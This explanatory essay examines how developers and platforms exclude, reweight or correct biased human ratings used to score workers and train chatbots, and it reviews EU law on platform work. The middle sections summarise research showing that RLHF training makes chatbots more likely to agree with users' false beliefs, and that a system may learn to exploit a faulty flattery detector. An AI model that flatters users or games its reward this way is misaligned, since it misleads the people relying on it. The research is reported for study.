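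In Rubel and colleagues' definition, someone launders her agency if five things are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
2. She arranges for another person or process to help cause the result.
3. She presents that person or process as having a quality such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures her own part in the result.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for what happened.

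Abolishing the subject may have been the right decision, but the chair still did wrong, because her colleagues can't ask for her real reasons if they think the committee made the choice. Another chair might expect the same result but appoint a committee because she believes departments should govern themselves. She isn't passing off her own decision as the committee's, because she only has to explain why she delegated.

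Rubel and colleagues mainly discuss software. When Uber raised fares at busy times, its co-founder Travis Kalanick said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." They object that Uber had designed the system that set the price.

Ratings can also be used to hide who made a decision. Thomas Liu's passengers gave him his star ratings, but Uber set the cutoff and decided what would happen to drivers below it. A platform that tells a driver "your customers decided" leaves out its own decision. A chatbot developer does the same when it drops raters who want gentle answers and then announces that people prefer blunt ones.

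OpenAI largely avoided this when it consulted the public on its Model Spec, because it said that it had made the final choices. In other cases, outsiders may struggle to tell whether this has happened, since an honest chair and a dishonest one could appoint the same committee. It helps to check whether the company published its selection rules in advance, promised to accept an unwelcome result, and has ever accepted one.

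### Answering for exclusions

Removing ratings is also a choice, even if the developer calls it data cleaning. The developer should publish its rules for excluding ratings and record each removal, along with the original rating, the rule used and the person who applied it. It can disclose that raters must pass hidden test questions without publishing the questions.

The record lets an auditor check whether removals skewed the results. Suppose users submit 5,000 ratings of a chatbot update, 40% of them thumbs-down, and the developer deletes 300 as spam. If the deletions were unrelated to the verdict, about 120 of the 300 would be thumbs-down. If 240 were, the deletions would raise approval from 60% to 62.6%. A spam campaign against the update might explain this, but the auditor can check only if the developer kept the deleted ratings.

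A company's private investigation of itself is weak evidence. Lyft told KQED that a study it had commissioned found no implicit bias in its ratings, but Lyft published neither the results nor the method.

Raters whose judgments the developer removes should also be able to appeal, as should workers who think a rating against them is unfair. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey concerned lost accounts rather than deleted ratings, and the workers reported their own cases, but it suggests automated decisions about workers are often wrong.

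An anonymous user whose thumbs-down is removed won't know she has anything to appeal. For open channels such as anonymous feedback, the auditor can review a random sample of removals instead of relying on appeals.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, gives workers several of these rights. Platforms must tell workers if they use customers' evaluations to monitor them, and explain which factors matter most in automated decisions. Workers can take their ratings and reviews to another platform, as long as this doesn't harm customers' data rights. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone, and the platform must give written reasons and a contact person who can discuss them. The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee automated decisions the authority to override them and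 protection from dismissal for doing so, because human oversight could otherwise become a formality.

These rules on automated management also cover self-employed people and online work. They should therefore protect many paid annotators, as well as drivers and couriers, if a platform organizes their work and uses software to monitor them or make decisions about them. But the rules apply only to work done in the EU, so they don't cover an annotator working in Nairobi.

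The directive could also make prejudice harder to detect. Every two years, platforms must evaluate how decisions made or supported by their automated systems affect workers, including their equal treatment. But platforms are not allowed to use those systems to infer anyone's race or ethnic origin from personal data, which seems to rule out at least some versions of the name-based method that researchers used to check the restaurant ratings. One way around this might be to ask workers to voluntarily tell an outside researcher their ethnicity.

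EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that all but four missed it. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* ("Only four countries met the deadline to protect food couriers, taxi drivers and parcel carriers"), names Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania as the four. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote the day before the deadline that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't even published a draft. Until a country passes its own law, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, but they may have other protections. In August 2026, before the Netherlands had adopted the directive, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated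 systems.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to manage how they collect, label and clean training data, and to examine it for bias. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate workers or assign them jobs based on their behavior, so a platform that trains its dispatch software on star ratings would probably have to comply.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lawmakers postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses such as employment until December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they mainly bought time. Even then, a general-purpose chatbot won't count as high-risk just because people rated its answers, so the duties won't cover most of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings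 and comparisons that train chatbots.

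## Choosing between exclusion, reweighting, correction and a better question

A developer that finds a defect in its ratings can remove the bad judgments (exclusion), change how much some judgments count (reweighting), subtract an estimate of the bias (correction), or ask raters a better question.

A platform asks 1,000 customers to compare two equally good workers, A and B. 900 of the customers are fair, and half of them choose A. The other 100 are prejudiced against B, and 80 of them choose A. In total, 530 customers, or 53%, choose A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns choices into scores, A's reward is higher than B's by ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12.

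### How a small bias decides every job

If the platform's software always picks the worker with the higher reward, A gets every job, although only a tenth of the raters are prejudiced and even they choose B a fifth of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which 51% of people prefer one chatbot answer and 49% prefer another. A chatbot trained only to maximize reward will always give the first answer.

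Chatbot training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a system starts by splitting the jobs evenly. After training, the odds that it picks A are exp(0.12/τ) to 1, where τ is the strength of the penalty. A gets 53% of the jobs when τ is 1, 77% when it is 0.1, and 92% when it is 0.05. The penalty can also preserve a bias in the starting model. A system that started by giving A 70% of the jobs would give A 72% with τ at 1, although only 53% of raters choose A.

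Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the brake with a term that rewards variety, so that the system gives each answer as often as the reward model's scores imply. On two small language models, this reduced the mismatch with those scores by 29% and 41%. In the example, A would get 53% of the jobs, which is far better for B, though B would still lose some work to prejudice. The method is a poor fit for questions of fact, because if 30% of raters preferred a wrong answer about a medicine, the chatbot would give it 30% of the time.

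In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that training makes a behavior more common when answers that show it tend to score higher, and that the very highest scores matter more the harder the system optimizes. They tested this on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring reply from larger pools increased agreement with the user on those questions and reduced it on the others.

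### Removing, reversing and subtracting

Suppose the platform has a filter that catches 60% of the prejudiced raters and wrongly flags 5% of the fair ones. It removes 105 people, 45 of them by mistake. Among the 895 who remain, A's share is 51.3% and the reward gap is 0.054. The filter has removed more than half of the bias, but A still gets every job.

| Remedy | A's share of choices | Reward gap | Who gets the jobs |
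|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 0.120 | A |
| Remove the 105 flagged raters | 51.3% | 0.054 | A |
| Reverse their choices instead | 49.4% | −0.024 | B |
| Find all 100 prejudiced raters and halve their weight | 51.6% | 0.063 | A |
| Subtract 0.10 from A's reward | | 0.020 | A |
| Subtract 0.15 from A's reward | | −0.030 | B |

The leftover bias matters so much only because the workers are equally good. Suppose instead that B is a little better, so 48% of the fair raters choose A. If everyone's choices count, A still leads with 51.2% and gets every job. After the filter, A's share falls to 49.4% and B gets every job. So a filter that misses some bias can still be worth using when one worker is better.

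Correction avoids removing anyone, but it needs an accurate estimate of the bias. The platform could measure this by having customers compare identical work from A's group and B's group. With 2,000 such comparisons, the margin of error on a gap of 0.12 is about 0.09, so the platform could easily subtract too little or too much. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 150,000 comparisons. It is more practical for the software to treat A and B as tied, and share the jobs between them, when the corrected gap is smaller than its margin of error.

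Shapira and colleagues work out a correction for flattery. It leaves the reward alone except when a reply agrees with a user's false belief, and then subtracts a penalty:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \tau \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\tau)$ over the agreeing replies, and $m_0$ is the same average over the correcting replies. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained system that stops it from agreeing with false beliefs more often than it did before training. In the worker example, the formula gives a penalty of exactly 0.12.

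The correction's weak point is the detector that classifies whether a reply agrees with the user. A chatbot can endorse a false belief just by choosing which facts to mention, which the detector may miss, and a system trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced flattery.

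### Finding the labels to remove

Developers rarely know which labels are bad. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 automatic methods for cleaning preference data, using four datasets. They trained a small Llama model on each cleaned version and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The most consistent method removed a comparison when more than half of six public reward models gave the recorded choice the lower score. This raised the average score on all four datasets, while reversing those choices instead of removing the comparisons gave lower scores than no cleaning on three.

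To see why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the comparisons that the committee had rejected in one dataset. Many began with a greeting, a vague question, or a request to describe products without any information about them. In these cases both answers were generic or invented, so reversing the label only rewarded a different bad answer. Some of the rejected labels were correct to begin with.

This is good evidence for removing labels instead of reversing them, but weak evidence about whose labels the committee removes. Yeh and Li had no answer key, so they couldn't count how many good labels they discarded. AI models did nearly all of the final judging, with a human check on 50 comparisons. A sincere minority preference that reward models don't reflect would look like an error when the committee cleans the data and again when another model scores the result.

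Influence functions offer a more targeted way to find suspect labels. They estimate how a reward model's errors on a small, trusted set of comparisons would change if one training label counted slightly more. Labels whose added weight would increase the errors are suspect. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this by reversing about 7% of 15,000 labels so that they favored longer answers. The method ranked a randomly chosen altered label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For labels altered to favor flattery, the figure was 71%.

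They also searched Anthropic's original helpfulness data for labels that favored length. People who checked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 wrong and 38 right, and called 15 ties. The checkers judged 13 wrong in a random 100. The method is therefore useful for choosing which labels people should recheck, but deleting everything it flags would discard almost as many right labels as wrong ones.

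Influence functions worked with as few as 50 trusted comparisons, though performance fell sharply when the trusted set came from a different dataset. Whoever chooses that set also decides what counts as bias. If it contains only answers the designers like, influence functions will find the raters who disagree with the designers.

### When exclusion removes the wrong people

Many filters remove raters who disagree with everyone else, which would make the bias worse in the worker example. Suppose each rater judges many pairs of equally good workers, one from A's group and one from B's, and the majority favors A's group each time. Prejudiced raters side with the majority 80% of the time and fair raters only 50%, so the filter removes fair raters first. If it removes 105 of them, A's share rises to 53.4%.

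In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters that judge raters only by their answers. They used two real datasets that still contained people whom earlier quality checks had identified as spammers: 19 of 123 raters in a study of harmful language, and 40 of 207 in a survey of crowdworkers. The filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of the raters. Beyond that, they increasingly removed honest people with unusual opinions, and the average answer moved away from the average among all the honest raters.

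The filters are designed on the assumption that spammers click at random. Most spammers in the study answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always chooses the most common answer agrees with other people quite often, so a filter based on agreement may keep that person and remove a careful annotator who disagrees with the majority. Only two datasets met the study's requirements, partly because most projects delete the spam and keep no record of it.

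There may also be no natural cutoff between consistent and inconsistent raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri et al., 2026) reports that in PluriHarms, a set of ratings of harmful requests, inconsistency varies smoothly from person to person and doesn't split raters into two groups. Any cutoff is therefore a choice, and one at the midpoint reportedly helped to flip 18.6% of the PluriHarms verdicts.

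A filter can do more damage than you would expect from its error rate if its mistakes fall on one community. In the worker example, the filter wrongly flags only 5% of the fair raters, or 45 people. But if all 45 come from a community with 50 raters in the sample, only five raters from that community remain.

Why judgments are excluded matters more than how many are. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes a dataset of preferences about text, images and other media, rated by a small group of PhD students. The researchers dropped 15% of the samples because the students couldn't agree on them. The remaining samples are more consistent, but a reward model trained on them learns nothing about questions on which even similar people differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a stricter procedure that was also fairer, because raters with rare opinions could stay if they gave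 sensible reasons. Its researchers removed more than 350 raters who had repeatedly failed checks. They also asked for a written reason for 28% of the preferences, and removed people who kept giving poor reasons, copied them, or seemed to have used AI to write them.

### Changing whose ratings count

Reweighting keeps every rater's judgments but changes how much they count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this when moderating online comments. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. The developer then specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for instance that it include six women or three Black jurors. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages each jury's predicted ratings and takes the median of those averages.

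Gordon and colleagues analyzed juries designed by 16 volunteer moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit. The moderators gave nonwhite raters 2.9 times their representation in the original data, where 74% of raters were white. These juries reached a different verdict from an ordinary classifier on about 14% of comments, mostly ones that people disagreed about. The ordinary classifier's average error was 1.12 points when predicting Black raters' scores and 0.83 when predicting Asian raters' scores. Predicting each person's scores separately reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

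Jury learning suits cases where too few of the people affected by a question gave ratings on it. It doesn't make anyone's ratings less prejudiced, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They also worry about jurors' privacy, and about companies using juries to avoid blame for their own decisions.

Other methods set the weights automatically. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives more weight to whichever group the model currently serves worst. *APPA* (2026) warns that training only on the worst-served group ignores the other groups and can stall once that group's results improve. It therefore gives every group some weight and adjusts the weights gradually.

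These methods protect minorities from being outvoted, but they can't distinguish neglected groups from prejudiced ones. If the 100 prejudiced raters counted as a group, a rule that minimized the worst-off group's disappointment would give A every job, because the fair raters don't mind who wins and only those who dislike B could be disappointed.

### Asking something else

The home-services platform's switch from stars to thumbs, and the experiments that followed, suggest that a clearer question can reduce prejudice in ratings before any filtering. Suppose the platform in the example asks whether each worker finished the job correctly, and this reduces the prejudiced raters' support for A from 80% to 60%. A's overall share would then fall to 51%, about as low as with the filter, without excluding any raters.

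The platform could also offer a "no difference" button, but it has to keep those answers. Suppose 800 of the fair raters press it, while the other 100 fair raters split evenly and the prejudiced raters answer as before. If the platform discards the ties, it removes most of the fair raters from the data. A then wins 130 of the remaining 200 choices, or 65%, and the reward gap rises from 0.12 to 0.62. If the platform keeps the ties, it can see that most customers find the workers equally good and divide the jobs between them.

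Sometimes the developer should change who rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery gets more reward when the person who wrote a question also rates the replies, because someone with a false belief will prefer a reply that agrees with it. If so, having someone else do the rating should weaken the effect. A developer could test this cheaply by collecting both kinds of rating for the same replies.

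### Matching the remedy to the defect

| Defect | First remedy | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The rater has no view or too little knowledge | Leave out that answer and ask someone who knows | Removing her answers on subjects she understands |
| Prejudice | Ask a clearer question, then correct the bias that remains | Removing people because they disagree |
| Pressure | Refuse the labels and ask again in safe conditions | Keeping the labels because they pass a spot check |
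| A stake in the outcome | Recusal on facts, one vote each on policy | Ignoring people who report their own needs |
| Influence by the AI system | Ask again after a fact-check, and ask an outsider | Penalizing agreement with beliefs that are true |
| Nobody answers for the judgment | Use it to find problems to investigate | Treating it as the public's verdict |

Developers may need to refuse coerced labels even when they are accurate, because a coerced choice has no authority and using it can reward whoever made the threat. Correcting the scores doesn't solve this. Suppose a supervisor orders 1,000 paid raters to choose A, and A is in fact the better worker. The developers could remove the order's effect from A's score if they knew how large it was, but the raters still wouldn't have made a choice.

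Reweighting doesn't help when a whole workforce is under the same pressure, because all the raters lean the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that such shared errors could plausibly survive training and reappear in the model, but it doesn't measure this effect. The developer has to improve the conditions and collect the judgments again, ideally from the same people.

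### Replacing human raters with AI

A supervisor can't intimidate an AI judge by threatening to cut its shifts. Shapira and colleagues also think their results support using feedback from explicit rules or AI models, which might avoid copying human raters' biases.

But an AI judge also learns from people. If the platform trained one on the 1,000 customers' judgments and had it pick the worker with the higher predicted score, it would pick A every time. The customers' 53% preference for A would become a 100% preference before the main training began.

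An AI judge's preferences also depend partly on the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. One developer had trained a reward model on each, using the same preference data. When these two scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest and the Llama version forms of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues traced such differences to the original language models, and found them surprisingly durable when they trained reward models themselves. So a developer's choice of language model brings some values into the reward model, even if people supply every label.

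Telling an AI judge which group's view to take doesn't reliably bring its ratings closer to that group's. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with those of people from different demographic groups. When not told whose view to take, the models came closest to white, college-educated raters. Telling models trained to follow instructions to answer as members of minority groups tended to move their ratings further from those groups' actual ratings, most of all on offensiveness.

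Hiring research shows how much a model's bias depends on its task. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which AI models screening résumés favored names associated with white people in 85% of cases. But *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring tools in India, found little or no average bias between groups when the models had a clear job description to match candidates against. When asked to invent example workers, the same models used names associated with historically disadvantaged castes and tribes less often than other names. *Can AI Judge You?* also warns that finding no significant bias doesn't mean a model is neutral.

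Developers can check an AI judge much as they would check the customers in the example. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes a test in which AI models compare two equally qualified résumés, one with added signs of the applicant's background. The researchers run each comparison twice with the order swapped, and a fair judge should prefer each résumé half the time. Having a person approve the AI's choice is a weaker safeguard. *BiasLab* cites an experiment in which people chose candidates from different groups equally often without AI, but followed a biased AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time.

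Combining human and AI labels may work better than using either alone. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an AI model label most comparisons and used a limited number of human labels for the people whose preferences the model predicted worst. Each person had a score between 0 and 1 for how accurately the labels represented their preferences. In the main setting, a small improvement for someone at 0.6 counted about four times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the trained models recovered 75 to 86% of the accuracy lost by using AI labels for everyone.

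That training experiment used invented profiles with synthetic preferences, so the savings may be smaller with real raters. Like other ways of protecting the worst-served group, the method also doesn't show why an AI judge predicts someone's ratings badly. The judge may have learned too little about people like her, or she may mark down workers like B for no good reason. The developer still has to find out which is true before paying for more of her ratings.
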